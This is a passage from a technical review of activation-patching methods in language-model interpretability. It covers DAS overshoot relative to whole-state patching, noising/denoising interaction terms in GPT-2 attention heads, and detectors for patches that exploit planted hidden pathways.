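If w points the same way for every pair, the range depends on a single angle θ, between w and the average change in the state:

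largest effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1 if the two directions coincide, 1.5 at 60 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees.

The largest average effect from patching a single direction can also be smaller than the whole-state effect. Suppose one pair has w = Δ = (1, 0) and another has w = Δ = (0, 1). Whole-state patching has an effect of 1 on each pair, but patching any one direction has an average effect of ½, because changing the direction to increase the effect on one pair reduces the effect on the other by the same amount.

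### What different objectives select

The network and the prompts fix the range, and the training objective determines where in that range a direction ends up. An effect-seeking objective keeps improving as the effect grows. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, as Arora and colleagues and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describe. This loss reaches zero only when the patched model is certain of the source answer. If the source run gives its own answer a probability of 0.6, copying a complete cut reproduces that 0.6, but training can still lower the loss by pushing the probability higher. Tigges and colleagues maximised the logit difference, which has no upper limit.

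A target-aimed objective is lowest when the patch has a chosen effect. One example is the squared difference between the patch's effect on each pair and T, the total effect of replacing the whole prompt. Methods such as class averages and linear probes use only the activations and their labels, not the patch's effect.

*Faithful bi-directional model steering via distribution matching and distributed interchange interventions* (Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposed CDAS, a variant of DAS that trains the patched model to match the source run's probabilities for all possible next tokens. It measures the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Bao and colleagues argue that objectives which maximise a probability make interventions prone to overfitting. In the example above, CDAS would train the patched model towards the source run's 0.6 and penalise 0.9.

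### Results at the last state before the output

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested these predictions at the readout, where whole-state patching has an effect of exactly T. No attention or MLP layer follows the readout, so an excess there cannot come from a hidden pathway in later layers.

The experiments covered fourteen models from six families, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-32B, and 90 tasks on grammar, sentiment, factual recall and indirect object identification. This gave 1,168 usable combinations of model and task. In 1,124 of them, some direction could exceed T. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of these, and its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. Training for ten passes over the data instead of one hardly changed this.

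They then changed only the objective, starting from the same initial directions. With the squared error aimed at T, the median distance from T was 3.0%. With CDAS, the median effect was between 0.91 and 1.06 times T, depending on the model. CDAS therefore removes most of the excess at this site on average, but it was less reliable on individual tasks, where its effects ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times T.

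The angle formula was accurate too. In tasks where every pair contrasts the same two answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which implies a largest effect of about 3.3 times T. Angles measured on the training pairs predicted the largest effect on new pairs with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. This test excluded Gemma-2-9B because it compresses its final logits, which makes the first-order theory less accurate.

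Two kinds of task departed from the general pattern, for reasons the theory explains:

- Cross-entropy failed to exceed T in 27 cases in which "ever" was the base answer. The models gave "ever" a probability of only about 0.003 to 0.006, so lowering it further barely improved the loss.
- On indirect object identification with twenty names, no single direction reached T in any model, as in the example of two pairs with different directions. With 16 or more directions, DAS exceeded T in every model.

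The excess also grew with model size. From the smallest to the largest of the three models in each family, the effect of DAS relative to T rose by a median of 16% in Pythia, 18% in Qwen2.5 and 29% in Llama.

### Results inside the network

Whole-state patching at a single position in an earlier layer is a partial cut, and its effect G has to be measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured G for 78 tasks in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, at every second layer. Of the 18,221 sites that the change in the prompt could reach, the effect of DAS with cross-entropy significantly exceeded G at 16,489. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 T.

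A site might have little effect alone because the network combines it with another position. To allow for this, they defined G* as either the effect of patching the site alone or the effect the site adds when one other region of the same layer is patched too, whichever is larger on the training pairs. DAS still changed the output at 4,300 sites where G* was not significantly above zero, and they call these effects off-route. Most were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but one in ten exceeded 0.43 T.

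Changing the objective helped less here than at the readout. Of the 4,630 sites where G* was not significantly positive, the following number had off-route effects:

| Objective | Sites with an off-route effect |
|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 4,300 |
| squared error aimed at T | 4,354 |
| CDAS | 3,720 |

CDAS reduced the number by only about 13% compared with cross-entropy. Its target is the source run's output, even at a site that passes on almost none of the difference between the prompts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used G as the target for the squared error instead, the learned effects stayed close to G across all the sites.

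An untrained direction can also have a larger effect than patching the whole state. Outside indirect object identification, patching along the average difference between classes had 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and patching along the average gradient had 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between these two had 2.11 times the effect. Training a direction to increase the effect steers it towards directions like this last one.

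### How a patch at one position changes attention

The decomposition also applies to attention scores. In an attention head, the weight that the last token gives to an earlier position depends on a score computed from the vector at that position. If a is the gradient of that score, patching the whole state changes the score by about a·Δ, and patching along d changes it by (a·d)(d·Δ). Even when a·Δ = 0, so that the real difference between the prompts does not change the score, patching along a well-chosen direction can raise it by ½|a||Δ|.

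A small attention weight can increase a lot. If the base run gives a position 1% of the attention, raising its score by 4.6 brings the weight to about 50%, so the last token reads much more from that position than it does in the base run.

To measure the role of attention, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches while holding all later attention weights at their base values. This removed 58% of the total amount by which DAS exceeded G, and 75% of the total effect of DAS at the off-route sites. Whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. The share varied by task and was much higher for negative polarity (choosing between words such as "any" and "some") than for subject-verb agreement.

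For example, in one task from the benchmark of Arora and colleagues, "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" calls for "any", while replacing "No" with "The" calls for "some". They inferred from the DAS results that Pythia-1b moves the negation from "No" to "that", then to "has" and then to the main verb. Whole-state patching confirms this path. But from layer 6 to layer 8, DAS still had an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 T at "No", where G* was at most 0.06 T. Holding attention fixed removed at least 97% of the DAS effect there. DAS therefore identified the right path but also highlighted a position that the network had largely stopped using.

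Holding attention fixed creates another hybrid state, with base attention weights and patched vectors, so these percentages do not divide the effect cleanly. The formula for a single head is also a poor predictor of which sites depend most on attention. Simple measures, such as how much the vector changes, predict this at least as well.

### Tests of other explanations

The negative remainder could belong to a different feature. In the example with x and y, suppose x encodes the concept under study and y encodes something else that happens to differ between the prompts. Patching x alone would then be the better experiment, and its larger effect would be correct.

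Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on six agreement tasks in which the source prompt changes both the noun and its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". They made new pairs that change only the number. At the readout, each model's median DAS effect was between 1.20 T and 2.14 T on the new pairs, and between 1.17 T and 2.09 T on the old ones. Changing only the noun had an average effect of 0.00 T. The DAS effect therefore did not come from the different noun, although these pairs do not separate grammatical number from other properties of the plural word.

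Overfitting to particular prompts explains only some of the results. On new templates for indirect object identification with two names, the effect of DAS at the readout exceeded T in all 13 models tested. The excess was less robust when the type of sentence changed. The median effect was 0.83 T when DAS was trained on one movie-review template and tested on others, and 0.45 T on grammatical constructions outside the training distribution.

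The choice of metric can hide an excess but does not create it. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* had already reported learned linear maps whose IIA exceeded the network's own accuracy. But IIA cannot show an excess when whole-state patching already gets every pair right. In 317 of the 1,103 readout cases where DAS exceeded T, both methods scored 100% on IIA.

### A three-step check

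Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect e next to a whole-state patch at the same site:

1. Measure G* with its uncertainty. At a complete cut it equals T.
2. Report e/G*. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and do not count it as extra evidence about the site.
3. If G* is not clearly above zero but e is, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

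In each case the patch is also repeated with attention held fixed. Once the second region for G* has been chosen, the check takes at most five patched forward passes per test pair. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with all effects in multiples of T. The first four rows use the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The last row uses "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very".

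| Site | e | G* | e/G* | e with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 0.43 |

At layer 10, patching the whole state at the verb "cherished" produces about a tenth of the total effect, and nearly all of the rest depends on changed attention. A researcher who saw only the DAS result would instead conclude that the verb carries most of the sentiment at that layer. At "very", most of the off-route effect remains when attention is fixed, so attention does not explain every such case.

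### Limits of the theory and of the reference

The first-order theory works well at the readout but less well in earlier layers, where DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention. The predicted excess also correlated only moderately with the measured excess across sites, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. The check does not depend on this theory, because it compares two measured effects.

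A more serious limitation is that whole-state patching at a single position also creates a hybrid state. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe G as the effect that the network produces at a site. This description is exact at a complete cut. Elsewhere, G is the effect of placing a source vector among base vectors, which may differ from that vector's effect in the source run. A value near zero could mean that later layers don't use the site, or that unpatched positions still carry the base answer and override the patch. G* allows for only one other region, so it misses effects that require three or more regions together.

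Whole-state patching is also the wrong reference when a hypothesis predicts something other than the source run's answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether models answering multiple-choice questions first find the position of the correct option and then retrieve its letter. Some of its source prompts change both the position and the letters. A patch that transfers only the position should make the model give the letter at that position in the base prompt, but copying the whole vector can also transfer the source letter. In Gemma-2 2B, the average IIA for the position was 79% with DAS and 43% with the whole vector. DAS would be expected to score higher here if it separates the two variables, so the difference should not be counted as inflation.

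## How a patched component interacts with the unpatched rest of the model

The effect of patching the whole state at one position can depend on the unpatched vectors as well as the copied one. Patching the same component in both directions shows how strong this dependence is. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues do this for attention heads and MLP layers. They analyse the results with concepts that epidemiologists use to study how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step, or mediator.

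### Four runs

The two prompts swap the roles of base and source when the patch is reversed, so it is easier to call them the clean prompt, a, and the corrupted prompt, a′. Let M be the component and Y the output, usually the logit difference. There are four runs to compare:

- Y(a), the clean run
- Y(a′), the corrupted run
- Y(a′, M(a)), the corrupted run with the component's clean activation (denoising)
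- Y(a, M(a′)), the clean run with the component's corrupted activation (noising)

The first two are natural and the last two are hybrids. Each hybrid gives one measure of the component's effect:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these the pure indirect effect and the natural indirect effect. The prompt is the treatment and the component is the mediator. The bypass is everything that reaches later layers without going through the component. For an attention head, the bypass is the residual stream entering the layer and the outputs of the other heads in that layer.

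### The debate over cross-world quantities

In medicine, the hybrid outcomes are unobserved. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which may affect recovery. To isolate the effect through aspirin, one would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken on the drug. But nobody knows that amount without giving the patient the drug. The resulting outcome is called "cross-world" because it combines one treatment with the value the mediator would have had under the other.

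Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, had already shown that randomising the treatment does not separate direct from indirect effects, and that also randomising an intervention that blocks the mediator does not separate them if treatment and mediator interact. They called such effects pure, and Pearl called them natural. The names are confusing because Pearl's natural indirect effect is the PIE above, not the NIE.

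Pearl showed that one can still estimate these effects from population data under certain assumptions. One is that the mediator's value under one treatment is statistically independent of the outcomes under the other, possibly after accounting for other variables. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) explains that checking this would require observing the same person under both treatments, with nothing carried over from the first to the second.

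Knee surgery, for example, may improve quality of life partly by increasing walking speed. Suppose a gene slows walking only in people without surgery and worsens scarring only in people with it. The gene then links walking speed without surgery to quality of life with surgery, although no experiment measures both in the same person. In one simulation, the true direct effect was −0.055 and the standard formula gave −0.017.

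Some critics consider a claim unscientific if no experiment can refute it. In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, Robins and Richardson (2010) try to reconcile these critics and their opponents by adding variables to the causal graph. In the expanded graph, the disputed effect can correspond to an ordinary experiment if intervening on the added variables makes sense.

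Pearl also defined path-specific effects, the effects a treatment has along chosen routes when the other routes are held at their reference values. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found the structure that prevents experiments from determining these effects. They call it a recanting witness, a variable that must behave as if treated along one route and as if untreated along another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream creates this structure around every component, because the same vector both enters the component and bypasses it. They therefore suspect that patching does not isolate a component's effect.

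This part of the analogy is weak. Avin and colleagues ask what one can infer from separate experiments on a population. With a neural network, a researcher can run the same prompt again with nothing carried over, record the mediator's exact value and insert it into the other run. The researcher can therefore measure both hybrid outcomes without an independence assumption. Vaidyanathan and colleagues themselves prove that denoising computes a path-specific effect exactly. The debate's other theme, the interaction between treatment and mediator, is more useful for patching.

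### The interaction term

If a component had the same effect whatever the bypass carried, PIE and NIE would be equal. Their difference is the interaction:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

This is a second difference, because it measures how much the component's effect changes when the bypass changes. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same formula for a term that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls mediated interaction. Changing only the bypass has the pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), and the total effect of changing the prompt is

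Y(a) − Y(a′) = PIE + PDE + INT

*How to use and interpret activation patching* describes an imaginary circuit in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron activates only if it receives both words. Let m be 1 if the head supplies "Nobel" and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the bypass supplies "Peace" and 0 otherwise. The clean prompt gives (m, b) = (1, 1), and a prompt of two random words gives (0, 0). The neuron computes m AND b, which equals mb. The table compares this with OR, where either word is enough, and with the average of m and b.

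| Later layers compute | Y(a) | Y(a′) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a, M(a′)) | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: mb | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR: m + b − mb | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| average: (m + b)/2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |

With AND, only noising has an effect, and with OR, only denoising does. In Pearl's example of the AND structure, a drug works only in combination with aspirin, and the patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. The treatment works even though its pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero.

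PIE and NIE both measure the component's effect, PIE with a corrupted bypass and NIE with a clean one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe PIE as the effect that flows exclusively through the component, and NIE as that effect plus interaction. The algebra is correct, but this description takes the corrupted run as the reference. If we swap the two prompts, the formula for PIE gives −NIE, so NIE is just as "pure" when the clean run is the reference.

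### How large the interaction can be

Let δM be the difference between the component's outputs in the two natural runs, and δB the difference between the bypass's contributions. Let Ψ be the function that the later layers compute from the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ ‖δB‖ max‖∇²Ψ‖

The interaction is at most the distance the component moves, times the distance the bypass moves, times the greatest curvature of Ψ (how fast its slope can change) within the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. In the AND example all three factors are 1, so the interaction of 1 reaches this limit.

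The bound requires a smooth Ψ, but two conditions make the interaction zero even without smoothness:

- The component or the bypass is the same in both runs.
- The effects of moving the component and moving the bypass simply add up. This is always true if Ψ is affine, meaning linear plus a constant.

Under the second condition, a mismatch between the component and the bypass adds no interaction, however far apart the prompts are. The interaction is also zero when the patch covers a complete cut, because each hybrid run then reproduces the output of one of the natural runs. The interaction can be small even when the bound is large, since Ψ may be nearly flat in the directions in which the two parts move.

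Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by ranking all attention heads by average PIE and by average NIE, then computing the rank correlation between the two lists.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| subject-verb agreement | singular or plural noun | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| indirect object identification | the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
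| gender bias | gendered word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | start year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| indirect object identification | three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| indirect object identification | three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | start year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In Greater-Than, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 32. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are. But the Greater-Than prompts differ in only two digits, so similarity of wording is a poor guide. The bound depends on how far the activations move and how curved the later computation is. The correlations also include every head, so some of the disagreement may be about how to rank heads that hardly matter.

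A second experiment gradually moved the patched activations of six GPT-2 small heads from their clean values to their corrupted ones. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the theory predicts when the curvature changes little along the path.

Interaction is much rarer in transformers compiled with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into model weights. Of 129 such programs, 99 had no interaction above 10⁻⁵ for any component and pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own directions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Interaction occurs only when an operation combines the patched variable with another that also changed, for example by comparing two counts. Researchers use these models to test methods for finding circuits, so a method can do well on them even if it can't handle interaction.

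### Name Movers and their backups

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts. The corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. The table identifies heads by layer and number, with each head's rank in brackets.

| Head | Role in the known circuit | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
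| 5.5 | induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

The induction head helps the model detect that a name occurs twice. Restoring its output in a prompt without a repeated name has almost no effect, but removing it from a clean prompt greatly harms the model's performance. By contrast, inserting the Name Mover's clean output strongly shifts the prediction toward the right name, while removing it from the clean run has little effect.

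When the Name Mover fails, other heads probably take over. Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Movers and identified eight backup heads that then affected the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* compares such backups to OR gates. Backup heads usually restore only part of the lost effect, about 70% by one estimate.

Four of the eight backups behave like Name Movers. All four have a negative interaction, and they rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE. This suggests that they have little effect in the clean run because the Name Movers already do the same job. If so, disabling the Name Movers should make the backups more important. The next table tests this by comparing each head's NIE before and after the three Name Movers are disabled.

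| Backup head | INT | NIE with Name Movers intact | NIE with Name Movers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | −0.37 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.1 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 10.6 | −0.13 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 10.2 | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.24 |

The four heads that resemble Name Movers are the first three in the table and 9.0. Of these, only 10.6 responds clearly. The largest changes are in 10.2 and 11.2, whose interactions are close to zero, and 11.2 switches from harming the answer to helping it. A negative INT therefore does not identify a backup. Wang and colleagues selected heads that had an effect after the Name Movers were disabled, whether or not that effect had increased, so some of their backups may contribute all the time.

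INT treats the rest of the model as a single bypass, so it cannot show whether one head compensates for another. To find that out, a researcher has to patch both heads.

### Patching several components together

For two components A and B, the effect of replacing both with their corrupted activations is

NIE(A and B) = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

The last term, the cross-interaction (xINT), is the change in one component's NIE once the other has been patched. Its sign convention is the opposite of INT's. If A and B feed an AND, patching either one lowers the output by 1, and so does patching both, so xINT is −1. Components that back each other up give a positive value, because patching one has a larger effect once the other has been patched.

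For larger sets, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the total is the sum of the individual NIEs plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets, so nobody can measure them all, and scores for single heads may not predict the effect of the whole set.

Replacing all 26 heads of the known circuit with their activations from the corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68, and the drop was smaller than for the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Replacing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's heads had already been replaced. Counting drops as positive, the cross-interaction between the two groups is −1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52.

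The same 118 heads thus help the right answer in one context and harm it in another. This may be partly because replacing only the circuit makes the other heads compute their outputs from a mixture of two prompts, whereas replacing all 144 heads at least makes all the heads' outputs consistent with each other. The experiment does not test this explanation.

A common way to evaluate a circuit is to disable everything outside it and check how much of the behaviour survives. Here that test gives the loss of 1.44, but it does not show that the outside heads have the opposite effect once the circuit is removed.

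Smaller groups show both kinds of relationship. All 36 pairings of an S-Inhibition head with one of the earlier heads that detect and pass on the repeated name had negative cross-interactions, as expected in a chain where each step depends on the one before. In Greater-Than, disabling the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and disabling the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Disabling both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, so each layer partly compensates when the other is disabled.

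### Interaction is not evidence of a hidden pathway

Interaction between a patched component and the rest of the model is ordinary nonlinearity and doesn't require a hidden pathway. For example, the "Nobel Peace" neuron has an interaction of 1, although it activates on natural prompts and stays off in both hybrid runs. Its hybrid combinations may even be natural, since a prompt can contain "Peace" without "Nobel".

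Conversely, a very unnatural state can have no interaction. In the earlier example of two activations with a correlation of 0.95, the source run gave (1.5, 1.5), the base run gave (−1.5, −1.5) and the patch gave (1.5, −1.5), a pair that practically never occurs. If later layers add the two numbers, the natural runs give 3 and −3 and both hybrids give 0, so

INT = 3 − 0 − 0 + (−3) = 0

Hidden pathways can also cancel out of the formula. Suppose the output is instead

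ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 2) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 2)

Both units are off in the natural runs, so both outputs are 0. Patching x₁ in one direction gives (1.5, −1.5) and an output of 1, and patching it in the other gives (−1.5, 1.5) and an output of −1. PIE and NIE are both 1 and INT is 0, even though each effect comes entirely from a unit that is off on natural inputs. Agreement between noising and denoising therefore does not show that a patch used the model's normal mechanism. To show that, a researcher has to check which units activate, or use tests that restrict which activations a patch may combine.

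### Using the interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against eliminating the interaction. Ranking heads by PIE would remove it, but would also push eight of the nine heads that detect and pass on the repeated name out of the top 26, where NIE places all nine. Making the prompts more similar, so that the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, almost removes the interaction and brings the two rankings close to agreement, but all four induction heads drop out of the top 26. Both prompts then contain a repeated name, so comparing them no longer tests how the model detects one.

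They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that researchers often treat this term as a statistical nuisance when it can be informative. In patching, a large INT indicates that a head's score depends on what the rest of the model is doing, so a ranking based on one direction may miss important heads. Measuring INT takes only one more patched run per head and prompt pair.

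The sign of INT is harder to interpret. Induction heads and Negative Name Movers both have a positive INT, but their cross-interactions with the S-Inhibition heads have opposite signs. The S-Inhibition heads depend on information from the induction heads, while the Negative Name Movers do more harm when the S-Inhibition heads are working. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could tell these cases apart because Wang and colleagues had already grouped the heads by function. In a model whose heads haven't been grouped this way, a researcher can use INT to find candidate heads to patch together, but still has to run the group experiments.

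## Hidden pathways planted in language models as a test with known answers

Grant and colleagues concede that they have no general way to tell which departures from natural states are harmful. Such a method is hard to test on a real language model, because nobody knows which successful patches worked for the right reason. Liu and Chen get around this by adding hidden pathways to pretrained models. They can then switch the pathways off and see which patches depended on them.

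The study uses GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. It comprises 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions. Each configuration is one combination of model, task, site, pathway type and random seed. Both totals include runs without a planted pathway.

### Planting a pathway

The two main tasks test subject-verb agreement and gender. In the first, the model chooses between "are" and "is" after a prompt such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the second, it chooses between "he" and "she" after a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that". The two prompts in each pair differ only in the number or gender of the subject, and Liu and Chen keep only pairs that the model answers correctly by a margin of more than 1 logit. They patch the residual stream at the subject or at the final token, in some layer L.

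A planted unit sits two or four layers higher and reads the state at the final token:

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

Here x is the rescaled vector that enters the MLP, and u is a vector of length one. The threshold b is 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit outputs zero on all these prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged. A patch activates the unit by raising u·x above b.

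Each configuration contains 24 such units. Half read directions in which x varies a lot, so a patch can activate them by overshooting an ordinary change. The other half read directions in which x hardly varies, like the dormant directions of Makelov and colleagues. The pathways come in four families, which differ in where the units send their signal.

| Family | Where the signal goes | What is unusual in the patched run |
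|---|---|---|
| silent | new units that write to the output | units that are otherwise always off |
| hijack | one existing MLP neuron | a neuron outside its usual range |
| distributed | 64 existing neurons | neurons outside their usual ranges |
| in-range | 128 existing neurons, each clipped to its usual range | only the combination of values |

In the in-range family, the usual range runs from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile of a neuron's values on the benchmark prompts. Each neuron is then marginally natural, but the 128 values are not jointly natural. Liu and Chen make the signal ten times stronger to compensate for the clipping. The trigger is the same as in the other families, so the vector entering the MLP still exceeds its natural maximum along u, even though the neurons' values are in range.

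### Labels and interventions

Liu and Chen compute the logit difference of every patched run with the pathways on and again with them off, and define two labels:

- An intervention is pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of the margin behind the model's answer.
- A wrong-mechanism success gives the source run's answer, but only as long as the pathways are on.

Suppose a patch produces the source answer with a margin of 3. If the margin falls to 1 without the pathways, the patch is pathway-dominated but still produces the source answer. If it falls to −1, the patch is a wrong-mechanism success, because it needs the pathways to produce that answer.

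These labels are exact only for the planted pathways. If the original model has a hidden pathway of its own, a patch that uses it is mislabeled as a genuine success.

Each standard configuration tests 1,500 interventions in seven equal groups. One group contains whole-state patches. Two add the average difference between the classes, multiplied by up to 3 in one group and up to 5 in the other. A fourth uses a DAS direction trained on the unmodified model and scales the patch by a factor between 0.2 and 4, and a fifth mixes this direction with a random one. The last two use DAS trained with the pathways present, one without restrictions and the other with restrictions described below. Many of these interventions are stronger than an ordinary patch, so the number of wrong-mechanism successes in the benchmark does not indicate how often they occur in published work.

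### Distances at the patched site

An obvious way to look for misleading patches is to measure how far the patched vector h lies from natural vectors at the same site. Liu and Chen test three such distances.

The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from h to the closest natural vector. It comes from research on recognising unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) recommends a version of it because this distance requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

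The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account. For a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, its square is

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the distance to the nearest class mean in this way. Liu and Chen calculate this distance in the 200 directions in which natural vectors vary most, and add a term for the part of h outside those directions.

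The local-PCA distance allows for a curved set of natural states. PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the directions in which a group of vectors varies most. For each natural vector x, the method takes the 30 nearest neighbours and keeps enough directions to explain 95% of their variation. These directions give a flat approximation to the set of natural states near x. The distance is the length of the part of h − x that lies outside these directions, minimised over all x.

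All three distances measure only the vector at the patched site, so they cannot detect a whole-state patch that fits badly with the vectors at other positions.

Liu and Chen also test Algorithm 1 of Grant and colleagues, which takes a patched state's departure from natural states and adds it to other natural states. They use 32 natural prompts and take the largest change in logit difference as the score. A large score means that the departure can affect the output in some context, but not necessarily that it affected the answer in the patched run under study.

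### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen propose a detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), that measures how much of the answer depends on unusual activity after the patch. It needs natural prompts but no information about which pathways exist.

1. For each of the two answers, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile, on natural prompts with that answer.
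2. Run the patched model and note its answer and the margin LD in favour of it.
3. Run the same patch again, but move every neuron that leaves its range for that answer back to the nearest limit. This proceeds layer by layer, so later layers respond to the corrected values.
4. Compare the new margin, LD_clamped, with the old one, and divide by m, the median margin on natural prompts.

HPC = max(0, LD − LD_clamped) / m

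A score of 1 means that clamping removed as much margin as the model typically has on a natural prompt.

We can try this on the small ReLU network of Grant and colleagues, where a patch flipped two states, one through the hidden unit r₃ and the other through r₁ at an ordinary value. Both patched states lie 0.87 from the nearest natural state, so the nearest-neighbour distance cannot distinguish them. Clamping can, because moving r₃ back to zero lowers the first score from 0.5 to 0 and removes the flip, while the second run has nothing to clamp and its score stays at 0.25.

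Range clamping, which Liu and Chen call HPC-L, can leave an unnatural combination of activations unchanged when each activation is within its natural range. Suppose two neurons, n₁ and n₂, each vary between 0 and 1 on natural prompts and always add up to 1. A patch that sets both to 1 keeps each within its range, so clamping changes nothing. But a later unit that computes ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1), which is always 0 on natural prompts, now outputs 1.

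Local projection (HPC-Loc) is meant to catch such combinations. Before clamping, it moves each layer's neuron values onto the flat approximation formed by their 30 nearest natural neighbours with the same answer. In the example, the pair (1, 1) moves to (0.5, 0.5) and the later unit switches off. HPC-PCA uses one approximation for all natural states with that answer instead of a local one, and HPC-S clamps only neurons that are active in fewer than 1% of natural runs with that answer. Projection can introduce errors, and in the small ReLU network it removed even the flip through r₁.

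Liu and Chen first compared the detectors on a small network that sorts synthetic inputs into ten classes. They set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the patches that depended on a planted trap, then counted false alarms on harmless changes in a null space. The three site distances flagged 93% to 100% of these changes, Algorithm 1 flagged 4%, and HPC flagged none.

### Results among successful patches

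Researchers usually interpret a patch only after it has produced the expected answer. The most relevant test of a detector is therefore whether it can separate patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism from other successful patches.

Liu and Chen score the detector with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than one drawn at random from the other successes. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to give the wrong-mechanism success the lower score. AUROC does not fix a threshold, so it does not measure how many of the patches above a given threshold would be false alarms.

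The table gives averages over configurations with at least five wrong-mechanism successes. "Visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed families, whose activity shows up in single neurons.

| Model and task | Local-PCA distance, all families | Range clamping, visible | Range clamping, in-range | Local projection, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gender | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
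| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
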